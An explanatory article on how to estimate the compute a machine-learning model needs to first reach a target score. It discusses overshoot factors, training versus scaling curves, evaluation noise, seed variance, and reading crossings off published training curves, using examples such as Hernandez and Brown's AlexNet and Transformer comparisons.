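# How much compute a model needs to first reach a target score

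## What is being estimated, and why total training compute overstates it

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency measures how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Computer scientists have long compared sorting methods similarly, by counting the work each needs to produce the same result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, consider one neural network algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark threshold with half the compute. Researchers repeat this comparison across several years to get a rate, usually stated as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed score to fall by half. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many image recognition networks at once and estimated a halving time of about nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

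Applying the rule directly requires knowing how much compute a new model had used when it first matched an older model's score, which developers seldom report. Most of the image-recognition papers that Erdil and Besiroglu collected don't even report total training compute. That total would be an overestimate anyway, because a new model usually trains well past the older model's score, and sometimes uses only a small fraction of its total compute to reach it.

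### Training runs and how to count their compute

A training run takes a network whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random and turns it into a working model. The training program feeds in a small batch of examples, such as images or pieces of text, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Each such update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Image models often train for dozens of epochs, while large language models may go through most of their text only once.

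The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, the loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A benchmark score is a result on a fixed test, such as the share of photographs that a model labels correctly. An efficiency study can use a fixed level of either one as its target score and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time.

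Neither measure separates better methods from more compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the plot sets loss against release date, so bigger runs, a better recipe or both could explain the acceleration. A recipe is the architecture, data and training method that stay fixed while the size of a run changes. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing each model's compute as well as its loss.

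Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Hours and dollars are easier to grasp, and hours suit a contest. AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, ranks entries by the wall-clock time they need to reach a fixed target (*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, 2026). Across years, though, hours and dollars also reflect improvements in chips and in how fully programmers use them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that entrants in a contest called DawnBench cut the dollar cost of reaching one image-recognition score 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in under a year. By comparison, the FLOP needed for the same score fell about tenfold over four years.

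Counting FLOP for a whole run takes one line:

Training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × examples per epoch × epochs

A forward pass is the calculation that takes one example from input to output. The factor of 3 also covers the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. For each layer, the program must calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as much compute as the layer's forward pass. The 2:1 ratio is a heuristic. It drops to about 1:1 for a network's first layer, for instance, and can reach 3:1 in other layers when batches are small.

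Training length can be counted in steps instead of epochs, since examples per epoch × epochs equals batch size × steps. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of notable models, uses steps to estimate the training compute of the Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose architecture most language models still use. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, which is a word or part of one. Training runs for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Multiplying these three figures together, and then by 3, gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

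Hernandez and Brown use 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the same model, more than three times as much. Their figure comes from the original Transformer paper and is training time multiplied by chip speed. Even people who count operations can disagree by a factor of two, because some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others, including Epoch AI, count it as two. These differences matter little if a study counts the old and new models in the same way, but otherwise the mismatch distorts the measured trend. The formula also covers only the final run. Failed attempts and the search for good settings can use far more compute, and Hernandez and Brown leave them out.

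### Training curves and scaling curves

Crossing compute is the training compute a model has used when it first reaches the target score. It is calculated with the same formula, counting only the epochs up to that point. The overshoot factor is total training compute divided by crossing compute. For example, the smaller version of the Transformer matched an older translation system about 20% of the way through its training run, according to figures its developers gave Hernandez and Brown, so its overshoot factor was about 5.

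That 20% came from a training curve, which plots one model's score against the compute, steps or epochs spent so far in its run. Efficiency studies also use scaling curves, which plot the final scores of several runs of one recipe against the compute each run used. The two look alike because both show improvement that flattens as compute increases. But every point on a training curve except the last comes from an unfinished model, which is usually worse than a finished model trained with the same compute.

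The reason is the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each training update changes during a run. Large updates make fast progress but leave the parameters jittering around a good solution until smaller updates let them settle. The standard choice for language models, the cosine schedule, raises the learning rate to its maximum early and then lowers it gradually, typically to a tenth of the maximum by the last step. Halfway through the run, the updates are still large, so much of the settling has yet to happen.

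*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a language model with 150 million parameters. The study used six training budgets and tuned a separate run for each, with a cosine learning-rate schedule that ended exactly at that budget. The budgets doubled from 1 to 32 times the amount of text that the 2022 Chinchilla scaling study recommends for a model of that size. The best final losses form a scaling curve, and the losses during each run form a training curve. A long run's training curve stays well above the scaling curve (higher loss is worse) for most of the run and meets it only at the end. A long run therefore reaches a given target loss at a larger budget than the scaling curve does.

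### Two meanings of crossing compute

So "the compute at which a model first reaches the score" can mean either of two things:

- (A) the compute that an existing run had spent when its score got there;
- (B) the compute that the cheapest run of the same recipe would spend if its designer built it to finish there.

In principle, the compute an existing run has used when it first reaches the target can't be less than the minimum needed, because stopping a copy of that run at that point is one way to reach the target. It is usually more, because of both the run's schedule and the network's size. Developers aiming for a high score choose a big network, which uses more compute on every example than a modest target requires. Hernandez and Brown, in their study of the compute needed to match the 2012 image model AlexNet, shrank a later network called ResNet-50 and reached the target with 2.1 times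 less compute.

The gap between A and B will vary from case to case. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports the same pattern as Meterez and colleagues for a model with 210 million parameters. At any given step count, the cosine run of matching length had the best loss. The experiments also included a model with a billion parameters and a schedule that holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only at the end. When the rate began to drop, some benchmark scores improved sharply along with the loss and others did not. If the target is on one of the benchmarks that did not, this effect might add little to the gap. Meterez and colleagues also found that averaging a model's parameters over recent steps, under a schedule that doesn't depend on the run's length, kept a single long run close to the scaling curve for most of the run. If developers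 had trained that way, A would be close to B for a network of that size. Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so they are better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size for frontier models.

Studies mix the two meanings mostly because A can be read off a published training curve, while B takes new runs, often several, since nobody knows in advance which one will need the least compute. The baseline is the older model whose score sets the target. Its final score is the target by construction, so its total compute is at least roughly a B figure, while the figure for its successor is often an A. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this in their own comparison, where only AlexNet had been "heavily optimized for AlexNet level performance". Comparing a B figure for the baseline with an A figure for its successor tends to understate the improvement.

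Other estimates use total training compute without locating the point where the model reached the target score. Epoch AI's database records total training compute, including that of any pretrained model used as a component, so figures taken from it include compute used after the target was reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates with capability scores and picks out the models that used the least compute yet to "reach or exceed" a given level, counting each model's total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts models into capability ranges with an upper end as well as a lower one, which at least excludes models that finished far above the target.

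### From crossing compute to a halving time

Suppose the compute needed for a score falls at a steady rate. Then the number of halvings between two models is the logarithm of the ratio of their computes divided by the logarithm of 2, and the halving time is the elapsed time divided by that number:

T = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(old compute / new compute)

The estimated halving time depends on which compute is counted for the new model, as an invented example shows. An old model needs 100 units of compute to reach its final score, which becomes the target. Two years later, a new model uses 50 units in total. Comparing total compute gives a ratio of 2, or one halving, so the halving time is 24 months. But the new model passed the target after only 10 units, which gives a ratio of 10, or about 3.3 halvings, and a halving time of about 7 months. If a run of the new recipe designed to end at the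 target took 6 units, the halving time would be just under 6 months.

The logarithm reduces the effect of errors in compute. If the crossing were at 20 units instead of 10, the halving time would rise to a little over 10 months rather than double to 14. Still, the entries that Epoch AI labels "Confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three either way, and in this example a threefold error in the new model's 10 units would put the halving time anywhere from 5 months to 14. An overshoot factor of 5 is a larger error, and it always overstates the compute that the model needed to reach the target. Its effect on a trend also depends on how much the baseline overshot.

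The same formula converts yearly rates into halving times. MIRI's analysis gives a 16- to 60-fold reduction per year, which is a halving time of two to three months. An earlier, much-cited estimate of about threefold per year gives a halving time of about seven and a half months.

### Who uses the result, and how they get it

People mostly want these numbers to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger budgets. OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's work compares compute to money. A fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, so compute budgets from different years need something like an inflation adjustment. Forecasters build this adjustment into their models. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by a factor for algorithmic progress to get "effective compute", which it uses to predict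 how long a task AI can complete.

To find where the gains come from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, they credited better data with a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models with a 3.7-fold gain, though they suspect that the data gains shrink for larger models.

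*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up figures to describe how an AI company might make this estimate itself. A 2026 model is trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 recipe to find that the old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, and records a gain of about threefold. The new model has no overshoot because its final score is the target. The uncertainty is instead in the old recipe's curve, which in this example has to be extrapolated to ten times the compute of the 2025 model.

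Most studies instead set the target at the old model's score, and there are four ways to find where the newer model crossed it. The first is to read the crossing off a published training curve. The second is an early-stopped rerun, which trains an existing model again and ends, or takes its measurement, when the model reaches the target. The third is to choose a run's size, length and schedule so that its final score lands on the target. The fourth is to take a model-size family, meaning several sizes of model trained with the same recipe, and interpolate between the sizes that finished just below and just above the target.

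## Setting the target and deciding when it has been reached

Each of these four methods needs a target score and a rule for deciding when a model has reached it. A study also has to choose a metric, the data to compute it on, a procedure for scoring the model, and how often to score it. Any of these choices can change the measured point at which a model reaches the target, so a comparison needs to use the same ones for both models.

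### The metric and the data

A target can be stated as accuracy or error rate without changing when a model reaches it, since 77% accuracy is the same as 23% error. Switching between loss and accuracy can change the result, because a model can match an older model's loss well before or after it matches the older model's accuracy. When language models split text into tokens differently, their losses are comparable per character but not per token, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer, harder predictions.

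Efficiency studies usually score models on held-out data, which the network never sees during training, because a network can lower its training loss by memorizing. Different held-out sets can give very different scores. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider, Nado and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, reports the results of training ResNet-50 20 times with the same recipe on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. The median error was 22.6% on ImageNet's standard validation images and about 34% on ImageNet-v2, a newer test set. A study that took its target from one set and scored the new model on the other would be off by more than 10 points.

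Developers also tune their settings against the held-out set, which can lower the apparent crossing compute without making the model any better on new data. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) looked for this effect in entries to DawnBench and a similar, later contest called MLPerf, in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. On 2,864 new photographs they collected from Flickr, the fast-trained models did about as well as a standard ResNet-50, or better. AlgoPerf's original rules guarded against the problem. For entries with adjustable settings, the organizers picked the settings that reached a validation target fastest, then timed how long those settings took to reach a separate test target.

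### The scoring procedure

The original AlexNet paper reports a top-5 accuracy of 83.0%. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. When Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, they got about 79% and used that as their target. They scored every model on a single square crop from the center of each image. Some original papers used other procedures, such as averaging a model's predictions over several crops, which usually raises the score.

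Hernandez and Brown list the procedure behind the original AlexNet figure as unknown, so some of the four-point gap may have another cause. But their other models fit the explanation. Their VGG-11 scored 6.2 points lower than the one in the original paper, which did not use a single crop. The gaps were smaller for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, at 1.9 and 0.5 points, and the original papers for both used a single crop.

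If the target had been the 83.0% reported in the AlexNet paper, but models were still scored on a single crop, the retrained AlexNet would have missed it by four points. SqueezeNet, a small network that matched the retrained AlexNet after 53 epochs, finished at 80.6% and would never have reached the target. Better models would have reached it later, so progress would have looked slower. The opposite mistake, scoring the new model on several crops against a single-crop target, makes the new model reach the target too early. Retraining the baseline and scoring both models with the same code avoids both problems.

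A study also has to decide which parameters to score, because some training methods score a running average of the parameters instead of the latest values. Mistakes here can look like slow learning. ResNet-50 contains layers that rescale their inputs using statistics collected during training. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, one AlgoPerf entry collected those statistics with one set of parameters and then scored a different set, which badly hurt its accuracy. A later version used the same parameters for both, and its accuracy curve stopped oscillating.

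### How an error in the score becomes an error in compute

To see how much a scoring mismatch matters, plot the score against the logarithm of compute, in base 2, so that each unit on the horizontal axis is one doubling. Close to the crossing, the curve is roughly a straight line with some slope, measured in points gained per doubling. If the measured score is too low by a certain number of points, the model has to climb that many extra points before it appears to reach the target. The extra climb takes that number of points divided by the slope:

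error in log₂ compute ≈ error in score / slope

An error in the target has the same effect. The halving-time formula also uses the logarithm of compute, so the error changes the calculated number of halvings between the two models.

The rule makes flat parts of a curve a poor place for a target. In this invented curve, each doubling of compute gains fewer points than the last:

| Compute | Score | Points gained in the last doubling | Error in compute from a half-point error in score |
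|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 2% |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 4% |
| 8 | 75 | 5 | 7% |
| 16 | 77 | 2 | 19% |
| 32 | 78 | 1 | 41% |

The curve reaches a target of 65 at about 2.8 units of compute, and a half-point error moves that to 2.7 or 2.9. It reaches a target of 77.5 at about 23 units, and the same error moves that to 16 or 32. If the curve levels off just above 78, a one-point error could put the target out of reach. Real baselines can end on a similarly flat stretch. AlexNet, for example, gained 0.3 points over the last 28 of its 90 epochs.

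Slopes differ widely across AlgoPerf's tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reports that when AlgoPerf's organizers made every target 10% easier, a standard training method reached the easier target on an ad-click prediction task in about 5% of the time it needed for the original, a difference of more than four doublings. On a language-modeling task, it still needed about 75% of the time, a difference of 0.4 doublings.

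A flat curve can still give a usable crossing if the score has very little noise. The advertising curve is very flat, but in the 20 reruns by Dahl and colleagues, the best and worst losses differed by only 0.13%. At the average slope implied by the easier target, that difference is an error of about 4% in compute, though the error is probably larger near the original target, where the curve is flattest. On one of the speech-recognition tasks, by contrast, the best and worst error rates differed by 51%.

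The point where a steep training curve crosses the target is precise but not always informative. Before Hernandez and Brown smoothed their learning-rate schedule, many of their models matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold and accuracy jumped. Small errors in the score would hardly have moved that crossing, but it depended more on when the schedule lowered the rate than on how good the architecture was.

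### How often to evaluate

Many training programs score the model once per epoch, which shows only that the model reached the target between two scorings. If a study records the later scoring, a model that reached the target partway through epoch *n* is counted as needing *n* epochs. It may have needed only slightly more than *n* − 1, so the study can overstate the compute required by up to a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1).

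Rounding up to a whole epoch adds at most 2% to the compute of a model that takes 50 epochs. The error can be larger for efficient models, which reach the target in fewer epochs. In Hernandez and Brown's study, the most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, matched AlexNet after 4 epochs. It could have crossed just after the third, so its measured compute could be up to a third too high, and the reported 44-fold gain could be as much as 59-fold. Over seven years the effect is small, because it adds at most 0.4 halvings to about 5.5 and shortens the halving time by about a month. If the two models were a year apart and the measured gain were only one halving, the true halving time could be 8.5 months instead of 12. When the baseline's crossing is the end of its run, its compute isn't rounded, so the error always makes progress look slower.

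Interpolation can estimate when a model reached the target without rerunning it. If a model scores 74% after three epochs and 80% after four, a straight line between the two scores crosses 79.1% at about 3.85 epochs. If the model is being rerun anyway, scoring it several times per epoch is better, especially early in the run, when each epoch is a large fraction of the compute used so far.

Frequent scoring takes time and gives random fluctuations more chances to reach the target. It also raises the best score that a run records. *Geometric priors for single-patch neural Calabi–Yau metrics on the quintic* (2026), a study of neural networks for a geometry problem from string theory, takes each full run's best result from 41 recorded validations and warns against comparing those results with results from studies that validate every epoch or every batch. The same caution applies when a baseline's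 best recorded score becomes the target, because a baseline scored a thousand times will tend to have a higher best score than an equally good one scored ten times.

### First touch and other rules for a noisy curve

The simplest rule is first touch, which counts the target as reached at the first evaluation where the score is at or above it. Hernandez and Brown counted epochs this way. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), a study of how networks learn algorithmic tasks, defines its crossing times the same way and states that accuracy need not stay above the threshold afterwards.

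Scores go up and down between evaluations, partly because large training updates keep moving the parameters. First touch records the crossing at the first score that reaches the target by luck, so it puts the crossing too early. Suppose a model's underlying score is still one point below the target, and each evaluation adds a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. One evaluation has about a 2% chance of reaching the target by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one evaluation reaches it is 21% over ten evaluations and 90% over a hundred. In a real run, the parameters hardly change between neighboring steps, so neighboring scores share much of their error and the chance over a hundred evaluations is below 90%. The bias still grows as evaluations become more frequent.

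A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, puts this sampling error at ±3.4 points for its benchmark of about 1,000 questions. Because a model answers the same questions at every evaluation, the error shifts the whole curve up or down instead of making it jump about, so smoothing can't remove it. Scoring the baseline on the same questions removes some of it, because a set that happens to be easy usually raises both models' scores.

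Dahl and colleagues show that noise can make it hard to tell which of two runs is ahead. They plot two ResNet-50 runs, which they describe as typical of their tuning experiments, that finished with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves cross several times, even when each shows only the best score so far, so which run is faster depends on the target. They therefore fix a target and measure how long a run takes to first reach it. This suits a contest, where timing has to stop as soon as an entry succeeds. A study with the complete curve can also use later scores.

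This invented example compares the alternatives. The target is 75.0, and the underlying score reaches it at epoch 16. Three runs of the recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

| Epoch | Underlying score | Run A | Run B | Run C | Mean of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
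| 13 | 74.4 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| 14 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| 15 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| 16 | 75.0 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 75.0 |
| 17 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| 18 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| 19 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| 20 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 75.7 |

The rules give these crossings:

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C |
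|---|---|---|---|
| First touch | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Smoothed curve (average of each epoch and its two neighbors) | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Sustained crossing (first of three scores in a row at or above the target) | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| First touch on the mean of the three runs | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In all three runs, the first epoch to reach the target comes too early, so averaging those three epochs gives epoch 13, which is still 19% too low. The scores have to be averaged across the runs at each epoch before looking for the crossing. This cancels much of the noise and gives the right answer here.

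With only one run, smoothing is the best substitute, but the choice of window can shift the crossing. An average of the current epoch and the two before it, which many plotting tools draw, lags the curve and would put run A's crossing at epoch 17. A window that spans a sudden drop in the learning rate blurs the resulting jump in score and can put the crossing before the drop. A sustained crossing tends to err late because one unlucky score restarts the count, as epoch 17 does in run B. A study can report first touch and the sustained crossing together as early and late estimates. For run A, that gives a range from epoch 12 to epoch 17, or about half a doubling.

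Rounding and first touch cause errors in opposite directions, so one can hide the other. If the same three runs are scored only at odd-numbered epochs, the first touches come at epochs 15, 19 and 13. Their average, almost 16, looks accurate only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### How much the crossing varies between seeds

Even with a good rule, two runs of one recipe can cross at different times. Coleman and colleagues measured this for MLPerf entries that ran on large numbers of chips:

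| Model and task | Epochs to reach the target (mean ± standard deviation) | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, translation | 7.2 ± 2.1 | 29% |
| GNMT, translation | 4.2 ± 0.4 | 10% |
| SSD, object detection | 53.6 ± 4.2 | 8% |
| Mask R-CNN, object detection and outlining | 14.4 ± 0.8 | 6% |
| ResNet, image classification | 82 ± 0 | 0% |

The time per epoch hardly varied, so almost all the variation in training time came from the number of epochs. ResNet's zero variation probably comes from infrequent scoring, or from a schedule that produces its last gains at a fixed epoch, rather than from every run learning at the same speed. The Transformer's 29% equals about 0.4 halvings, as much as the largest possible rounding error for EfficientNet-b0.

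Variation can be larger when a network sits on a plateau before it improves. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured how long networks stayed on such a plateau, using three seeds for each of a range of conditions. Across conditions, the standard deviation ranged from 22% to 71% of the mean, with a median of 31%. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable variation in the number of epochs that a Go-playing program needed, even between runs with the same seed. One general source of such differences is that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

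Scoring each model more often or on more questions does little about variation between training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates this variation from evaluation noise for agents in a simulated grid world. With one evaluation per run, the study would need 43 seeds to detect a five-point gap between two types of network. With four, it would still need 36, because most of the variation came from differences between trained networks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* likewise found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error of its benchmark.

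Averaging over more seeds reduces the uncertainty, but only with the square root of the number of runs. If single runs vary by 30%, it takes nine to estimate the average compute needed to reach the target to within about 10%. This is practical for small image models but not for a large language model that its developer trains once. A study of such a model has to estimate its error bar from smaller models or from repeated runs of similar ones.

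The baseline also needs repeated runs, because a single lucky run would set the target too high. To set AlgoPerf's targets, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings for each of four training methods, then ran the best combination of method and settings 20 more times. They used the median of those runs' best scores as the target, so half of the runs missed it.

Runs that never reach the target complicate any average of the compute needed to reach it. When Coleman and colleagues ran some DawnBench entries five times each, only three or four of the five runs reached the required accuracy. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) describes a good entry in the contest's category for small photographs that passed the 94% target in 41 of 50 runs, with scores from 93.7% to 94.5%. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* leaves such runs out of its average crossing times and specifies that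 the averages cover only successful runs.

Leaving out failed runs can greatly understate the compute needed to reach the target. Suppose six of ten runs reach the target after 10 epochs, and the other four stop after 15 without reaching it. The successful runs average 10 epochs, but all ten runs used 120 epochs in total, or 20 per success. AlgoPerf instead assigns failed runs an infinite time and takes the median over repeated runs, which is finite as long as more than half succeed.

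A study can also estimate when a run that missed the target would have reached it. For its tuning experiments, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* fits a power law to the best score so far and extends it to at most twice the time limit. This preserves information about runs that nearly reached the target. But when a run has nearly stopped improving, a small error in the score where the fitted curve levels off can greatly change the estimated time to reach the target.

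## Reading the crossing point from a published training curve

Many papers print a training curve for their main model. If the curve passes through the target score, a reader can estimate the crossing compute without training anything. The steps are to find a curve of the right metric, read numbers off it (or ask the authors for the crossing point), convert the horizontal axis to FLOP, find where the curve reaches the target, and work out how far off the estimate could be. The result is an A figure, specific to one existing run.

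### Finding a usable curve

Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish training curves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss, but it plots the loss over time, as OpenAI's chart does, so readers can't tell how much compute a model had used when it reached a given loss.

When a model's training curve isn't published, researchers mostly have to compare total training compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. Comparing totals is reasonable here because the two models' final performance was similar.

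Papers often plot training loss, because the training program already calculates it at every step, but the target is a test score. For image networks, memorization lowers training loss, but the program may also distort the images to make the task harder, which raises it. A language model that reads its text only once sees each batch for the first time, so its training loss is close to its held-out loss on the same mixture of text. But two developers rarely use the same mixture, so one model's training loss is a poor target for another.

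A quick check is to compare the last point on the curve with the final result in the paper's tables. If they disagree, the curve probably comes from a different scoring procedure. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, read published curves for programs that learn to play Atari video games and found that the curves rarely reached the maximum scores the papers reported, a gap too consistent to be noise. Because the gap was second largest for DQN, the oldest program in the comparison, later progress may look faster than it was.

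Smoothing is harder to detect, because many captions don't mention it. On a steadily rising curve, an average over the last 1,000 steps lags the raw score by about 500 steps, which matters little at step 100,000 but a lot at step 2,000.

### Getting numbers off the page

The researchers who trained a model have the original log, so asking them for the crossing point avoids any error from reading it off a plot. Hernandez and Brown did this twice. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's developers, gave them the relevant points from its training curves. Mingxing Tan, who co-developed EfficientNet, gave them the 4 epochs that their 44-fold headline result depends on. Those 4 epochs come from a run Tan did for them with one epoch of warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises, instead of the usual five. The drawback is that nobody else can check a point sent privately.

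The alternative is to digitize the plot. In a program such as WebPlotDigitizer, the user clicks on known tick marks, then on the curve, and the program converts screen positions into values by linear interpolation. On a logarithmic axis, it interpolates the logarithm of the value. Suppose the ticks for 10,000 and 100,000 steps are 200 pixels apart, and the curve reaches the target 120 pixels past the 10,000 tick. That is 60% of the way, so the crossing is at 10^4.6, or about 40,000 steps, whereas treating the axis as linear would give 64,000.

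Most accuracy tests of plot-digitizing programs come from other sciences. The physiology study *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* compared 80 digitized values with the researchers' own measurements and found an average error of 0.85%. The ocean chemistry paper *A Global Oceanic Dataset of Dissolved Organophosphate Esters* recovered 94–100% of the true value for large concentrations and 100–120% for small ones.

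On a linear axis, the same misreading causes a larger relative error at small step counts, which matters because efficient models reach the target early. If 100,000 steps span 500 pixels, a two-pixel misreading is 400 steps, which is an error of 0.5% for a crossing at step 80,000 and 20% for one at step 2,000. On the logarithmic axis above, a two-pixel misreading is an error of about 2% anywhere.

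Many figures in machine-learning papers are vector graphics, which store the coordinates of every point instead of an image. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes software that reads those coordinates directly. Sun and Xiao estimate that digitizing by hand gives two or three significant figures and that their method gives three to four. Axis calibration limits the precision, because the numbers printed beside the ticks are rounded. In an audit of figures whose source data were public, the median error was about 0.09%. The software fits both a linear and a logarithmic scale to the ticks and keeps the better fit, which guards against the mistake in the example above.

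*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refit the formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a language model's final loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. No table of the study's runs had been released, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the more than 400 runs from a scatter plot. Each point is the final loss of a separate run rather than a stage of one run, but the digitizing problems are the same as for a training curve. The model-size axis had labels but no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label lined up with its value. Color showed the loss on a scale of only 256 shades, which limited the recovered losses to a precision of about 0.01.

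The recovered data were accurate enough to reveal an error in the published fit. That fit implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gave about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Sun and Xiao later decoded 115 runs from the vector figure. Their uncertainty range for the formula's key exponent was nearly the same as that of Besiroglu and colleagues, and both were more than 40 times wider than the published range, so digitizing noise did not cause the disagreement.

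Whether a precision of 0.01 in loss is enough to locate a crossing depends on how steeply the loss falls with compute. In the refitted formula, doubling the compute of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens lowers its loss by about 0.08, if the extra compute goes equally into a larger model and more text. An error of 0.01 in loss is then an error of about 9% in compute. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, a doubling lowers the loss by only about 0.018, so the same error in loss becomes an error of about 46% in compute.

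### Converting the axis to FLOP

Epochs and steps can be misleading measures of compute. In Hernandez and Brown's experiments, Wide ResNet-50 matched AlexNet's score after 7 epochs, while AlexNet took 90. But Wide ResNet-50 needs about 15 times as many operations per image, so it used 16% more compute than AlexNet to reach that score.

If every training step uses the same amount of compute, the compute needed to first reach the target score is the run's total compute multiplied by the fraction of the run completed at that point. If the total is known, a paper's remark that the model reached the score "about 20% of the way" through training is enough for an estimate.

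The shortcut fails when the compute per step changes. Some image recipes start on small pictures and move to larger ones. Suppose a run uses pictures 128 pixels wide for the first half of its steps and 224 pixels wide for the second. The larger pictures have about three times as many pixels, and compute grows roughly in proportion. The first half of the steps then uses only about a quarter of the compute, so a model that reaches the target at the halfway step has an overshoot factor of about 4, not 2. Batches that grow during the run also raise the compute per step. In these cases, the reader has to add up the compute stage by stage.

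### The translation and Go examples

Hernandez and Brown's main result came from training image models themselves, but an appendix to their 2020 paper estimates progress in translation and the board game Go from points on other developers' training curves. For translation, they compared the Transformer with Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier. Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The base Transformer, the smaller of two versions, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ in total and reached Seq2Seq's level around 20% of the way through its run:

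4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

Without the 20% adjustment, the gain would be only 12-fold. The same calculation was done for GNMT, a translation system from one year before the Transformer, which took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The big Transformer's full run took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it matched GNMT's score 68% of the way through, so the gain is ninefold.

One calculation for Go starts from an existing estimate that AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute in total than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it reached that level with 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about eight, times less compute. This assumes that every step used the same amount of compute.

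| Older and newer system | Years apart | Share of run at crossing | Gain from total compute | Gain from crossing compute | Halving time from total compute | Halving time from crossing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, base Transformer | 3 | 20% | 12× | 61× | 10 months | 6 months |
| GNMT, big Transformer | 1 | 68% | 6× | 9× | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 1 | 56% | 4.4× | 8× | 5.6 months | 4.0 months |

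The appendix appears to contain a copying mistake. Its description of the 68% point repeats the wording used for the 20% point, that the *base* Transformer reached *Seq2Seq* level. One model can't first reach the same score at two points in its run, and the calculation multiplies the 68% by the big model's total compute. The 68% most likely marks where the big Transformer reached GNMT's level. If it belonged to the base model's run, the gain over GNMT would be 62-fold instead of ninefold, and the halving time would be two months.

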